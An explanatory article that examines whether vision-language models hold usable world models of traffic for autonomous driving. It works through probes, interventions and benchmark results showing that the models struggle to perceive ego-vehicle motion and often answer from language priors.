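# Large language models as world models for autonomous driving

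## What would it mean for a language model to be a world model of traffic?

A vision-language model (VLM) is a language model that also takes images or video as input and answers in text. Research groups, some of them at car makers and suppliers, have begun to build VLMs into driving systems. The model receives images from the vehicle's cameras and either advises the software that plans the vehicle's path or plans the path itself.

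Conventional driving software uses a sequence of modules to detect objects, predict their motion, and plan how to drive. Hu, Liu and colleagues (2025) criticize this design in their survey, *Vision-Language-Action Models for Autonomous Driving*, because its hand-written rules fail in rare situations and its perception errors grow as they pass through the modules to the planner. A language model has learned from a great deal of text about the world, including rare situations, and its developers hope that this knowledge will help it drive.

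That hope assumes that the model has some usable internal picture of how a road scene moves and what causes what in it. Such a picture is usually called a world model, and Sreeram, Wang and colleagues (2024) used that term when they asked whether multimodal models have one for driving, in *Probing Multimodal LLMs as World Models for Driving*.

### A state and a rule for changing it

A world model consists of a state and a transition rule. The state is a set of variables that describes the scene at one moment. The transition rule gives the probability of each state that might come next, depending on the present state and on what the vehicle does:

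p(next state | state, action)

*A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea from cognitive science through control theory, where engineers chose the state variables by hand and took the rule for how they change from physics, to current systems, in which a neural network learns both from data. Using such a model involves estimating the current state from everything observed so far and then predicting how that state will change. *Do Vision-Language Models Have Internal World Models?* (Gao, Pi and colleagues, 2025) calls these stages perception and prediction and tests VLMs on each separately.

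The state of a road scene has to include the speed, acceleration and heading of the ego vehicle (the one carrying the camera). It also has to include the type, position, orientation and velocity of every other road user nearby, along with the lanes, signals, obstacles and right-of-way rules. *Kinematics-Aware Latent World Models for Data-Efficient Autonomous Driving* (2026) treats driving as a partially observed problem because the ego vehicle cannot observe other drivers' exact intentions or the road behind an obstruction. A good state therefore also includes probabilities, such as the chance that someone will step out from behind a parked van.

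Suppose the ego vehicle is driving at 15 m/s (54 km/h), 25 m behind a car driving at 10 m/s (36 km/h). The gap closes at 5 m/s, so if neither driver does anything, the cars collide after 25 / 5 = 5 seconds. Between two camera frames half a second apart, the gap shrinks by 2.5 m, and the lead car looks about a tenth larger in the later frame.

One still image cannot show how fast the lead car is moving. If the ego vehicle is travelling at 15 m/s, a lead car at 15 or 20 m/s would not be hit, but it would look the same in the image as a slower car at the same gap. A still image holds some hints about speed, such as motion blur or the kind of street, and *Speed in the Blind Spot* (Winter, Englmeier and Flohr, 2026) uses single frames as a baseline to measure how well a model can do with hints alone. Two frames give only the closing speed. To find the ego vehicle's own speed, a model also needs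 the motion of the background or a speedometer reading.

An early experiment shows that a world model can improve control even if the system doesn't run an explicit simulation at each decision. *World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) trained a small controller to drive in a racing game seen from above. With only a compressed code of the current frame as input, the controller wobbled, missed sharp corners and averaged 632 points; a slightly larger controller reached 788. Adding the internal values of a memory network trained to predict the next frame's code raised the average to 906, above the 900 that counts as solving the game. The controller used these values directly, without playing out alternative futures before acting.

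In the example, the ego vehicle now brakes at 5 m/s². The table gives the gap when the ego vehicle brakes, when it takes no action, and when the other driver brakes instead.

| Time | Neither brakes | Ego vehicle brakes at 5 m/s² | Lead car brakes at 5 m/s², ego vehicle does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 25 m | 25 m | 25 m |
| 0.5 s | 22.5 m | 23.1 m | 21.9 m |
| 1 s | 20 m | 22.5 m | 17.5 m |
| 2 s | 15 m | 25 m | 5 m |
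| 3 s | 10 m | 32.5 m | collision at 2.3 s |

After one second of braking, the ego vehicle has slowed to 10 m/s and the gap has shrunk by only 2.5 m, and then the gap starts to grow. By the same arithmetic, the ego vehicle can begin this braking as late as 4.5 seconds from the start, when 2.5 m remain, and still avoid a collision. To predict under an action, a model has to produce the right column from the same starting state for each action, including actions that nobody took. The state should include the lead car's brake lights because, as the last column shows, the lead car's braking cuts the time to collision from 5 seconds to 2.3.

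Learning what usually goes with what is not enough for this. In recordings of human driving, hard braking goes together with danger, because people brake when something is in the way, and a model that had learned only the association might expect braking to end badly. (The computer scientist Judea Pearl's causal hierarchy makes the difference between association and intervention exact.)

In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) use a less demanding definition. They require only that a network represent the state of the world in a form that a simple function can read, and they leave the effects of actions to future work. By that standard, a network that represents the speeds of both cars has a world model even if it cannot predict what braking does, although it meets only half of the definition above.

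Li and colleagues do not accept good behaviour as sufficient evidence of a world model, though many other researchers judge by behaviour. A program could predict every position in tic-tac-toe from a stored table of move sequences, and they find it unhelpful to say that such a program has a model of the game. The case for examining how a program works internally is that a stored table fails when a case is missing from it, and the language model was put in the vehicle to handle unfamiliar cases.

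### From camera image to driving command

Most open VLMs share one layout, which *Probing Visual Concepts in Lightweight Vision-Language Models for Automated Driving* (Theodoridis, Mohandas and colleagues, 2026) follows stage by stage. A vision encoder divides the image into patches and computes a list of numbers for each. A projector, usually a small network, converts these lists into the format the language model uses for words. The language model then processes the image patches and the words of the question as a single sequence and produces its answer one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. In Qwen3-VL-2B, which is small enough to be a candidate for a car's on-board computer, the vision encoder has about 300 million parameters, the projector 100 million and the language model 1.7 billion.

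A VLM receives video as a handful of frames. Winter and colleagues use five, half a second apart, which cover about two seconds of driving. The model's design reserves no component for speed, gap or any other variable of the scene. A classical world model keeps a state and updates it with each observation. Many recent models built on the transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, instead work from a fixed window of recent observations each time, and Wang and colleagues call them "stateless". If a VLM represents the state of the road scene at all, it must do so in its activations, the numbers the network computes between input and output.

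Driving systems use a VLM's output in three ways. In the most cautious design, the VLM gives high-level advice, such as to slow down for a cyclist who is about to merge, and a conventional planner computes the path. Hu and colleagues call this a dual-system design and give DriveVLM as an example. This design lets the planner hold the vehicle to physical limits and safety constraints.

The VLM can also write the trajectory as text. A trajectory is usually a list of waypoints, which are (x, y) positions the vehicle should reach at set times, and a language model can output these coordinates as it outputs words. *ADriver-I* (Mao, Jia and colleagues, 2023) does something similar with direct commands, completing a sentence with numbers for speed and steering angle.

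The remaining option is an action decoder, a separate network that computes the trajectory from the VLM's activations without going through text. Some decoders calculate a single path, some score candidate paths and choose one, and some start from random noise and refine it step by step into a path. A VLM extended to output driving actions, as text or through a decoder, is called a vision-language-action model (VLA).

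How well a test of the model's verbal answers predicts its driving depends on the vehicle's design. If a planner acts on the VLM's advice, a wrong answer can directly cause a wrong manoeuvre. If a VLA has a separate decoder, the decoder computes the trajectory from the model's internal activations rather than its text. Such a VLA could describe a scene correctly and still steer into the car ahead, and it could also steer well after getting the description wrong.

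The term "world model" is also used for video generators. *VehDyn* (2026), a benchmark for vehicle dynamics, counts GAIA-1, GAIA-2, Vista and the Cosmos family among them. These systems predict future camera frames from earlier frames and often a planned motion of the ego vehicle. If a VLM forecasts, it does so in its activations and in words rather than in images. The Cosmos name covers both kinds of system, since the Cosmos-Reason models that Winter and colleagues test are VLMs.

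Researchers also disagree about what "world model" means. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025), a survey on robotic manipulation, reports that Nvidia's definition includes generating video, while other researchers require predictions that depend on the action and are made in a compressed internal representation. Dependence on the action matters in practice because, according to *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a predicted future that looks plausible but does not follow from what the robot did is of limited use for control. A forecast in words has the same limitation if it does not follow from what the vehicle does.

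ADriver-I combines a language model with a video generator. The language model writes the speed and steering angle, the video generator uses them to draw the next four frames, and the first of those frames goes back to the language model as the new current view. This loop can run indefinitely, but the video generator does the predicting, so good results would be weak evidence that the language model can predict anything.

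### Questions, probes and interventions

The most direct test is to question the model and score its verbal answers. Questions can cover the transition rule as well as the state. Gao and colleagues take a state, an action and the true next state from a simulator, then create wrong options by changing the action or by applying the same action to a different starting state. The wrong pictures closely resemble the right one, so a model has to predict the action's effect to tell them apart.

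Scores on such questions measure how well a model answers them for scenes like those in the test, but not how it arrives at a right answer. Most cars in most recordings drive forwards, so even a model that ignores the video will often be right if it answers "forwards". Researchers call an answer visually grounded when it depends on what the image shows, and a high score alone does not prove such grounding. The cause of a wrong answer is also unclear. As Theodoridis and colleagues point out, the vision encoder may have missed the relevant detail, the projector may have degraded it, or the language model may have received it but failed to use it.

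Linear probes can help to separate these cases. A linear probe is a very simple classifier or regression that researchers fit to the activations of a model:

ŷ = W h + b

Here h is the list of activations at one layer, and W and b are the numbers to fit. If the target is speed, ŷ is an estimate in km/h. If the target is a yes-or-no feature, such as a pedestrian ahead, the sign of ŷ gives the class. Researchers run the model on a set of images without changing it, store the activations, fit W and b on some scenes and measure the error on others. Winter and colleagues fit their probes on 6,000 samples from 547 scenes and test them on 150 different scenes.

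The probe is limited to a linear formula because a large network in place of W might work out the speed itself, and its success would then be evidence more about the probe than about the model. Even a linear probe can overstate what the model has computed if the quantity was already easy to read from the raw input. Li and colleagues therefore compare the probe's results with those of the same kind of probe applied to the input or to the output of a random function.

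A successful probe shows that the information is available at that layer, but it does not show that later layers use it. Li and colleagues illustrate this with a network in which one part of the activations contains a perfect world model and the output depends entirely on the other part. The worry is realistic because activations are long lists of numbers, and some linear formula applied to a long enough list will often match a simple aspect of the world by chance.

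A failed probe is also weak evidence that the network lacks the quantity. The network may store it in a non-linear form, or the researchers may have lost it when they compressed the activations. For example, averaging over all image patches removes information about where things are in the picture, so for questions about left and right, Theodoridis and colleagues also average each side of the image separately.

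To find out whether a model uses a piece of information, researchers have to change it and see whether the output changes. The input is the easiest thing to change. Winter and colleagues shuffle the order of the frames, and they write a false speed for the ego vehicle into the prompt to test whether the model relies on the text over the video. Theodoridis and colleagues use the driving simulator CARLA to build counterfactual pairs, which are two images that are identical except for one chosen feature, such as whether a pedestrian is present. Controlled changes can expose odd dependencies. Gao and colleagues varied one property at a time and found that models tended to judge blue objects as moving faster than green ones.

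Intervening on activations can test whether a network uses the information a probe finds. Li and colleagues retell the classic example, a network that Alec Radford and colleagues trained in 2017 to continue product reviews. One of its neurons tracked whether the review was favourable. Setting that neuron to one produced positive text and setting it to zero produced negative text, so the network was using the neuron's information. The equivalent test in a driving model would be to shift the activations in the direction that a probe associates with a pedestrian ahead and see whether the planned trajectory slows.

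The remaining target is the model's stated reasoning, the explanation it writes before or alongside its answer or trajectory. If a researcher changes "the light is red" to "the light is green" in that explanation and the trajectory stays the same, the explanation did not determine the trajectory in that case.

An intervention that changes the output proves that the output depends on the thing changed, which questions and probes cannot prove. It does not prove that the dependence is sensible, since a vehicle that brakes for an inserted pedestrian might also brake for a poster of one. An intervention on activations that has no effect is harder to interpret, because a transformer's layers share information and, as Li and colleagues note, a change may have to reach several layers at once to be effective.

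### How to read the scores

Every accuracy should be compared with the chance level, the score expected from random answers. Chance is 50% with two equally frequent options and 20% with five. Theodoridis and colleagues rescale accuracy by subtracting the chance level and dividing by the difference between a perfect score and chance, so that chance becomes 0 and a perfect score becomes 1. An accuracy of 60% then becomes 0.5 on a question with five options and 0.2 on a choice between left and right.

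Accuracy is also misleading when one answer is much more common than the rest. In Winter and colleagues' test of ego speed on the nuScenes driving dataset, the vehicle stands still in 17% of the samples, moves slowly in 27% and drives faster than 18 km/h in 56%. A model that always chose the fastest class would be right 56% of the time without using the video. Macro-F1 guards against this by scoring each class separately and averaging the scores with equal weight. Each class's score combines precision (for example, the share of the model's "stopped" answers that are right) and recall (the share of stopped scenes that the model labels "stopped"). Always choosing the fastest class would score 0.72 for that class and 0 for the other two, giving a macro-F1 of 24%. Random guessing in proportion to the class frequencies would have an expected macro-F1 of 33%.

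The classes are so coarse that both cars in the collision example, at 54 and 36 km/h, fall in the one above 18 km/h. A model could therefore answer every question on this test correctly and still fail to detect that one car is closing on the other. Estimates in km/h are usually scored by mean absolute error (MAE), the average size of the difference from the true value. If the true speed is 54 km/h and a model gives 50, 60 and 40, the errors are 4, 6 and 14 and the MAE is 8 km/h. In the collision example, an error of up to 8 km/h in the lead car's speed could put the estimated time to collision anywhere between 3.5 and 9 seconds, when the true value is 5.

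Mean absolute error (MAE) has no chance level, so Winter and colleagues compare it with the error from always guessing the median, which is the best constant guess. The median speed of the other vehicles in their test is 0.7 km/h, because more than half are standing still. A low average error on such data can hide large errors on the vehicles that move.

The average displacement error (ADE) of a predicted trajectory is the average distance in metres between its waypoints and those of a reference trajectory, normally the one a human driver took. Suppose the human in the example braked at 5 m/s² and had travelled 12.5, 20 and 22.5 m after one, two and three seconds. A model that predicts steady driving puts the vehicle at 15, 30 and 45 m, so its errors are 2.5, 10 and 22.5 m and its ADE is 11.7 m. A safe change into an empty lane at steady speed would have about as high an ADE, but a trajectory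 that brakes correctly and runs one metre too far to the right, where a cyclist may be riding, has an ADE of only 1 m.

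## Can a model tell from video how the car and the traffic are moving?

In a 2024 study later published in *IEEE Robotics and Automation Letters*, Sreeram and colleagues asked six VLMs basic questions about driving footage, such as whether the car was going forwards or backwards. The best model on that question, OpenAI's GPT-4o, was right 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models and their scores are long out of date, but some of the study's findings have held up on newer models.

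### Seven questions about a drive

Besides GPT-4o, the researchers tested its predecessor GPT-4V, Anthropic's Claude 3 and three smaller models (LLaVA-1.6, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-v2). They asked:

1. Is the ego vehicle moving forwards or backwards?
2. Is it accelerating or decelerating?
3. Is it turning left or right?
4. Is another vehicle speeding?
5. Is traffic causing the car to slow down?
6. Can the car keep going in its lane, now that an animal, an object or a low-flying plane has appeared?
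7. Which of three trajectories drawn on the image is the best to follow?

The researchers built the Eval-LLM-Drive dataset from real and simulated footage. They recorded the real footage while driving a Lexus around Cambridge, Massachusetts, by day, at dusk and at night. They made the simulated footage with DriveSim, a simulator they built to reconstruct recorded nuScenes scenes in 3D. They could change how the ego vehicle moved and add cars, animals, barriers or a plane.

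The researchers showed the models each video as a single image, a grid of three, six or nine frames taken half a second apart. Each frame was only 399 by 224 pixels. In the prompt, they explained the order and spacing of the frames, asked the model to describe each one, and then asked for an "educated guess".

| Question | GPT-4o | GPT-4V | Claude 3 | Three smaller models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forwards or backwards | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.48–0.50 |
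| Accelerating or decelerating | 0.48 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.45–0.50 |
| Left or right | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.51 | 0.48–0.50 |
| Speeding vehicle | 0.74 | 0.53 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| Heavy traffic | 0.77 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.65 |
| Object or animal | 0.73 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.20–0.27 |
| Plane | 0.70 | 0.63 | 0.53 | 0.50–0.67 |
| Choice of trajectory | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.25–0.30 |

GPT-4o did better on other road users than on the ego vehicle's own motion. Its traffic score is weak evidence that it perceives motion, because a crowded road is visible in a single frame. The speeding question is a better test. The prompt stated that the ego vehicle was driving at the speed limit, and the simulated clips contain a second vehicle whether or not it is speeding, so the model can't infer speeding from that vehicle's presence alone. GPT-4o scored 0.77 on those clips.

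When asked whether the car was moving forwards or backwards, most of the models nearly always answered "forwards". GPT-4V, InstructBLIP and MiniGPT4-v2 did so for every clip, LLaVA-1.6 for 97% of them and Claude 3 for 87%. For GPT-4o, Sreeram and colleagues give 75.8% in a table and 78% in their text, a difference of about two answers in 120. If the table is right, GPT-4o answered "forwards" 91 times, and since 67 of its answers were correct, it must have classified 49 of the 60 forward clips and 18 of the 60 backward ones correctly, mistaking 70% of the backward clips for forward driving.

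Sreeram and colleagues tried to get GPT-4V to answer "backwards" by making the motion more obvious. In DriveSim, they placed a barrier in front of the ego vehicle and had the vehicle back away from it. GPT-4V described the barrier as further away in the second frame, and by the sixth it described everything in the scene as smaller and more distant. It still guessed that the car was moving forwards. The researchers suspect that the cause is the training data, in which vehicles mostly drive forwards. This is one example from one model, but the error is hard to explain as a failure to see, since GPT-4V had evidently picked up the change in distance.

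Adding a car for comparison did help GPT-4V with the speeding question. In 94% of clips, the model had answered that nobody was speeding, whereas Claude 3 had reported a speeding vehicle in 87.5%. When the researchers took a scene that GPT-4V had got wrong and added a car travelling at the ego vehicle's speed, the model correctly identified the speeding vehicle. They conclude that it needed a clear reference point, which real roads often lack.

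### What 20 videos can establish

Each of the first five questions used 20 real and 20 simulated videos. Each video appears as three grids, with three, six and nine frames, which gives 120 answers per question. But the three grids show the same manoeuvre on the same street, so a model that gets one wrong is likely to get the others wrong too. If all 120 answers were independent, random guessing would score within 9 percentage points of 50% about 95% of the time. If only the 40 videos are independent, that margin grows to about 15 points.

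The right margin of error is somewhere between the two. With either margin, GPT-4o's scores on forwards or backwards (0.56) and on acceleration (0.48) are within chance, while its scores on speeding and traffic are above chance. Its 0.63 on left or right may or may not be above chance, depending on the exact margin. Comparisons within the study are even less certain. For instance, GPT-4V seemed to do better with extra frames on sharp bends and worse on gentle ones, but only 20 simulated videos cover the two kinds of bend combined.

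The planning test is weaker than the rest. It has 20 items, made from five scenes with four arrangements of obstacles each. A model choosing at random would get a third of them right on average, and would match or beat GPT-4o's 9 correct answers about one time in five. The middle path is right in two of the four arrangements, so a model that always chose it would get 10 correct answers, more than any model got with the original prompt. The wording of the prompt also mattered. It asked only for a path that stayed in the lane, and Claude 3 went from 9 correct answers to 11 when the researchers added "while avoiding obstacles". Each item is a single image, so the test would reveal little about motion even with more items.

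The researchers could not legally reverse down a public road for long, so they made the backward clips by playing forward footage in reverse, choosing footage with no other moving road users. This is a fair substitute geometrically, because a front camera on a reversing car records much the same view as forward footage played backwards. But everything else in these clips suggests ordinary driving, and real cars rarely reverse along an open road at normal speed. The clips are therefore useful for testing whether a model relies on the images or on what usually happens, but they are a poor guide to how often it would make this mistake in traffic.

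### Moving objects and moving cameras

In 2025, Gao and colleagues tested how well models perceive motion in scenes without traffic. Their benchmark, WM-ABench, covers 23 abilities with more than 100,000 simulated test cases, and they ran it on 15 models. In the motion tasks, the model receives four to eight images of objects such as cubes and spheres moving across a table or floor. It must identify which object moved, which was faster, where one was heading or what path it took.

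The models did relatively well at detecting motion, but almost all of them were close to chance at working out the path, which requires combining the images. Paid human participants were near-perfect or far ahead of the models on all the perception tasks.

Simulated cubes look unlike anything on a road, so Gao and colleagues also rebuilt some tasks from real recordings. On the path task, eight models scored between 23% and 40%, where guessing would score 25%. The same models scored at or near 100% on colour and shape. The researchers report about 50 items per real-world task, but the path scores are all multiples of one thirtieth, which suggests 30. With so few items, even the 40% that two models reached is only marginally better than guessing.

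Results for speed were more mixed. Models compared speeds more accurately when the difference was large, so they do respond to speed to some extent. But their judgements also depended on colour. For example, they tended to judge blue objects as faster than green ones. Gao and colleagues measure this kind of interference by changing one property while holding the others fixed, then calculating how far accuracy deviates from its average, as a share of that average. Suppose a model compares speeds correctly 60% of the time for red objects, 50% for green and 40% for blue. The average is 50%, the deviations are 20%, 0% and 20% of that average, and the measure is their mean, about 13%. A model that kept speed and colour as separate variables in its state would score close to zero.

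Gao and colleagues also tested whether the models predict badly because they perceive badly. They scored predictions of what would happen next only in cases where the model had correctly reported that an object was moving and what its colour and shape were. For four leading models, accuracy rose by 1 to 4 points on sliding and falling objects, but it fell slightly on collisions for three of them. The researchers conclude that the models lack physical knowledge. That may be true, but none of the three check questions covered the object's speed or direction, so a model could answer them all correctly and still misjudge the motion.

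Newer models did much better on the benchmark's driving task, in which a model sees one CARLA image and an action and picks the image that shows what happens next. GPT-4o scored 60%, Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's o3 scored between 81% and 85%, and people scored 98%. The largest gain in judging which of two movements lasted longer was 7.3 points. Gao and colleagues tested these newer models on only 100 cases per task, so a gain of that size could be noise.

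Models have made similar progress on ordinary video. *Thinking in Dynamics* (Huang, Wen and colleagues, CVPR 2026) introduced Dyn-Bench, a benchmark of 7,000 four-option questions on about 1,000 videos from eight existing datasets. One group of questions concerns how the camera moved and where it pointed, which is close to asking about the ego vehicle's motion, although the benchmark is not a driving test. GPT-4o scored 47.2% on these questions, GPT-5 60.9% and Gemini 2.5 Pro 60.7%. On the scale that sets chance to 0 and a perfect score to 1, GPT-4o scored 0.30 and GPT-5 0.48. Always choosing the most common answer would score 33.5%, so the newer models are clearly using something in the videos, though the benchmark doesn't establish that it is motion. GPT-5 scored 47.3% on questions about the movement and timing of several objects relative to each other.

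Qwen3-VL-235B has the best overall score on Dyn-Bench, 65.3%, but its ranking needs some caution because it also generated the questions. Human annotators reviewed them, but a model may still do better on questions it wrote. Huang and colleagues also tried to improve a smaller Qwen3-VL model's performance by giving it a written description of each object's position and movement, and its average rose from 62.8% to 68.3%. However, they had used the same kind of description to generate the questions, so the added text probably contained some of the answers.

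### The 2024 questions on newer models

Sreeram, Aasi and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Temporal Gap*, returned to the three questions about the ego vehicle's motion, this time with six open models that accept video directly: VideoLLaMA2, three generations of Qwen-VL, InternVL 3.5 and MiniCPM-V 4.5. They made 200 clips in CARLA for each of six motions (forwards, backwards, left, right, accelerating and decelerating) and gave the models between 8 and about 20 frames from a ten-second clip. This design addresses the objections to the earlier study's small sample and its grids of tiny frames.

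All six models answered "forwards" for each of the 400 forward and backward clips. Two of the Qwen models also answered "left" for every turn, and MiniCPM-V 4.5 answered "decelerating" for every change of speed. InternVL 3.5 was the most accurate model on turns, at 67%, but it recognised 95% of the right turns and only 39% of the left ones.

The camera in these simulated clips films the car from outside, which is not what a driving system would see, so Sreeram and colleagues also recorded 60 real clips from inside a car, ten for each motion. All the models again scored exactly 50% on whether the car was moving forwards or backwards. On whether it was turning left or right, Qwen3-VL was correct on 17 of the 20 real clips and InternVL 3.5 on 15. With only 20 clips this is suggestive at best, but it agrees with the 2024 result, in which left or right was the only question about the car's own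 motion where GPT-4o seemed to do better than chance.

The researchers then tried to help the models. Drawing a green box around a parked car, to give the model a fixed object to compare against, made almost no difference except for Qwen2-VL, which went from 50% to 65% on telling forwards from backwards. Showing one labelled example of each motion helped some models considerably. Qwen3-VL reached 73% on turns and 77% on changes of speed, but stayed at 50% on telling forwards from backwards. In Qwen2-VL, the examples mostly replaced one fixed answer with another. It labelled every turn "left" without them, and recognised 92% of the right turns and 6% of the left ones with them.

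The researchers also explained to the models that a static object which grows larger is getting closer, so the car is moving forwards. This lowered Qwen3-VL's scores from 77% to 69% on changes of speed and from 73% to 61% on turns. Having the rule in the prompt was not enough to produce the right answer, just as GPT-4V got the barrier case wrong even though its own description included the relevant observation.

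The models do seem to contain information about the direction of motion. Sreeram and colleagues trained small classifiers on the visual activations that go into the language model, and these classifiers separated forward from backward clips with 65% to 100% accuracy, depending on the model. After fine-tuning on 320 clips, all six models reached 100% on the same question. But the researchers did not test single frames or shuffled ones, and they acknowledge that the appearance of individual CARLA images may reveal the answer. High scores on these clips therefore do not yet prove that the models represent motion.

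All six are open models, mostly with 7 or 8 billion parameters, and larger commercial ones might do better. A search in October 2026 found no study that put these questions to the frontier models released that year. *EgoDyn-Bench* (Schäfer, Gao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest substitute. It tested more than 20 models, including the late-2025 models GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Gemini 3 Pro.

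EgoDyn-Bench has 1,000 three-second clips, half from nuScenes and half from the CARLA simulator, with a filter applied to make the simulated clips look real. Each clip has 14 questions about things such as the direction of a turn, how hard the vehicle brakes, and the order in which events happen. The correct answers come from the vehicle's measured speed, acceleration and rate of turn, which a program sorts into categories using fixed thresholds. Scores are balanced accuracy, which is the share of each category that the model gets right, averaged across categories, so a model that always gives the same answer scores no better than chance.

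For comparison, the researchers ran several methods that estimate motion from the video without a language model. One is visual odometry, which tracks points from frame to frame and uses geometry to calculate the camera's movement. These methods can answer only six of the 14 questions, so the last column covers those six.

| System | All 14 questions | Six shared questions |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro (preview) | 47.0% | 59.6% |
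| GPT-5.1 | 45.2% | 55.1% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 38.9% | 52.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 38.0% | – |
| Visual odometry | – | 63.8% |
| Learned optical flow (RAFT) | – | 59.6% |
| Learned odometry (TartanVO) | – | 54.4% |
| Simple optical flow | – | 47.0% |

Qwen3-VL-8B scored 33.5% from the questions alone, without any images, which is not far below the scores in the first column. Two VLAs trained for driving, RoboTron-Drive and ImpromptuVLA, scored 38.6% and 37.8%, no better than general models of similar size.

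Schäfer and colleagues conclude that classical methods outperform VLMs. In their results, visual odometry does outperform the VLMs, but Gemini 3 Pro equals RAFT and beats the other two classical methods. The comparison may also be unfair to the VLMs, because the researchers wrote rules to convert each classical method's measurements into answers, whereas the VLMs had to guess the thresholds. A VLM could estimate lateral acceleration correctly and still be marked wrong because it used a different threshold for "high". Making all thresholds up to 50% stricter or looser barely changed the ranking of the models, but that does not show how much the hidden thresholds lowered the models' scores.

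Qwen3-VL-8B scored 38.9% with the video frames in order, 39.0% with them shuffled and 37.0% with only the first frame. It scored 33.5% without images, so the first frame alone accounts for about two thirds of its gain from the video. If its answers depended on motion, shuffling should have lowered its score, since a car speeding up and a car slowing down can produce the same frames in opposite order. The main results include this check only for Qwen3-VL-8B, so Gemini 3 Pro's higher score may reflect some use of motion.

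Schäfer and colleagues also gave Qwen3-VL-8B the vehicle's motion as text, using eight summary figures such as its average and maximum speed. The model scored 59.6% with this text alone, and adding the images lowered its score to 54.7%. Its best score, 62.2%, came from images together with speeds and accelerations listed moment by moment. The researchers report that adding images gained 2.6 points, but that figure compares this best score with the one from the summary text alone, so the text format changed too. The model could evidently use measurements of motion that it had failed to get from the frames. But even with those measurements, it got well over a third of the questions wrong by this measure, and poor vision cannot explain those errors.

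## Does it answer from the image or from habit?

Qwen3-VL-8B scored nearly as well on EgoDyn-Bench when it received no images. The wording of a question often makes one answer more likely, and a model trained on a great deal of text will have learned which one. Researchers call this learned expectation a language prior.

In mathematical terms, a visually grounded model computes

p(answer | question, image)

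A model that relies only on its prior computes p(answer | question). Priors are useful in moderation, and human drivers also expect the car ahead to keep going straight. But a prior is most likely to be wrong in rare scenes, which are the ones the language model is meant to handle.

Driving questions are easy to answer from habit. In DriveLM-nuScenes, a widely used set of questions about nuScenes scenes, "going straight ahead" is the right answer to 78.6% of the questions about the ego vehicle's next movement. If a question asks about "the object at (480, 520)" in the front camera, the model can guess the object's heading from its position alone. When a question asks what the driver should do, advice such as "be cautious" or "maintain a safe distance" suits almost any scene.

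### Taking the images away

In *Are VLMs Ready for Autonomous Driving?*, Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025) introduce DriveBench, a benchmark for testing how well models can answer from such habits. They took 200 moments from DriveLM-nuScenes, each with images from six cameras, and made 15 damaged versions of the images, with faults such as darkness, fog, snow, water on the lens, a dead camera and motion blur. With clean images and no images as two further settings, the benchmark has 17 settings and 20,498 questions. They tested 12 models, including GPT-4o and two models fine-tuned for driving.

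Damaging the images barely changed most models' accuracy. People, tested on 15 of the 200 moments, did much worse with damaged images. The researchers then replaced the images with black ones. The table gives accuracy on two kinds of multiple-choice question, one about how another road user is moving and one about what the ego vehicle will do next.

| Model | Road user's movement, with images | Without | Ego vehicle's behaviour, with images | Without |
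|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 59.0% | 59.5% | 25.5% | 24.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 (13B) | 50.0% | 50.0% | 32.5% | 33.0% |
| Phi-3.5 | 56.5% | 58.5% | 36.5% | 40.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (7B) | 59.0% | 56.5% | 30.0% | 23.0% |
| LLaVA-NeXT | 55.0% | 34.5% | 33.5% | 24.0% |
| Phi-3 | 54.5% | 17.5% | 26.5% | 30.0% |
| Qwen2-VL (72B) | 60.0% | 23.5% | 23.0% | 36.5% |
| People | 93.3% | – | 69.5% | – |
| Random guessing | 33% | – | 25% | – |

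LLaVA-1.5 scored 50.0% on movement both times because, as Xie and colleagues found, it always answered "going ahead". "Going ahead" must be the right answer to half of these questions, even though the researchers had rebalanced the data. The best model's 60.0% with images is unimpressive when compared with this 50% rather than with the 33% for random guessing. The models received single frames by default, which makes movement hard to judge, but people's accuracy shows that the images usually contain enough information.

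On the movement questions, four of the seven models stayed within three points of their original score when the images were removed. The other three fell by 20 to 37 points, and two of them scored below chance, which suggests that they often gave no answer. These three evidently depended on the images, although with images they were no more accurate than the rest. The behaviour questions are weaker evidence of habit, because most models were already close to chance with images and had little accuracy to lose.

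The selection of scenes may also have favoured answers from habit. According to the first version of the study, Xie and colleagues preferred cases that GPT-4o had interpreted correctly, which probably include some it got right by guessing the usual answer.

Fine-tuning on unbalanced data can make the habit stronger. DriveLM-Agent, one of the two driving models, scored 95.6% on movement questions from the original, unbalanced dataset. When Xie and colleagues set all the visual features that reach its language model to zero, it still scored 90.7%. Its score on the behaviour questions fell more, from 58.8% to 35.9%.

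When asked directly what was wrong with a damaged image, 10 of the 12 models identified weather and lighting faults correctly more than half the time, but they rarely mentioned the faults unprompted. When the question itself mentioned the fault, accuracy on questions about movement fell for most models, by up to 14 points for GPT-4o, and some models replied that the image did not allow an answer. Xie and colleagues conclude that the models are aware of the damage but still answer from general knowledge. However, a word like "snowy" might have the same effect with a clear image, in which case the drop would be another response to wording.

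### What the scoring rewarded

Many of DriveBench's questions are open-ended, so the answers have to be graded. Older benchmarks use measures such as ROUGE-L, which count how many words an answer shares with a reference answer. DriveLM-Agent led the other models by a wide margin on ROUGE-L, but a language model used as a grader gave higher scores to GPT-4o and Qwen2-VL-72B. The DriveBench paper concludes that DriveLM-Agent had mainly learned the phrasing of the reference answers from fine-tuning.

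The language-model grader, GPT-3.5-turbo, also has problems. In one example from Xie and colleagues, it scored an answer 86 out of 100 when it was given only the correct answer for comparison, 65 when it was also given the question, and 60 when it was also given a description of the object being asked about. The grading scheme also rewards explanations, so people, who gave none, scored only 47.7 on the movement questions despite getting 93.3% of them right.

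By this measure, GPT-4o scored 75.8 with images and 73.2 without them on questions about what the ego vehicle should do. Four other models scored higher on these planning questions without images than with them. Questions about what would happen next were harder to answer without images. GPT-4o lost only about two points on them, but four models lost more than 35. There were just 61 such questions, so the exact figures are uncertain.

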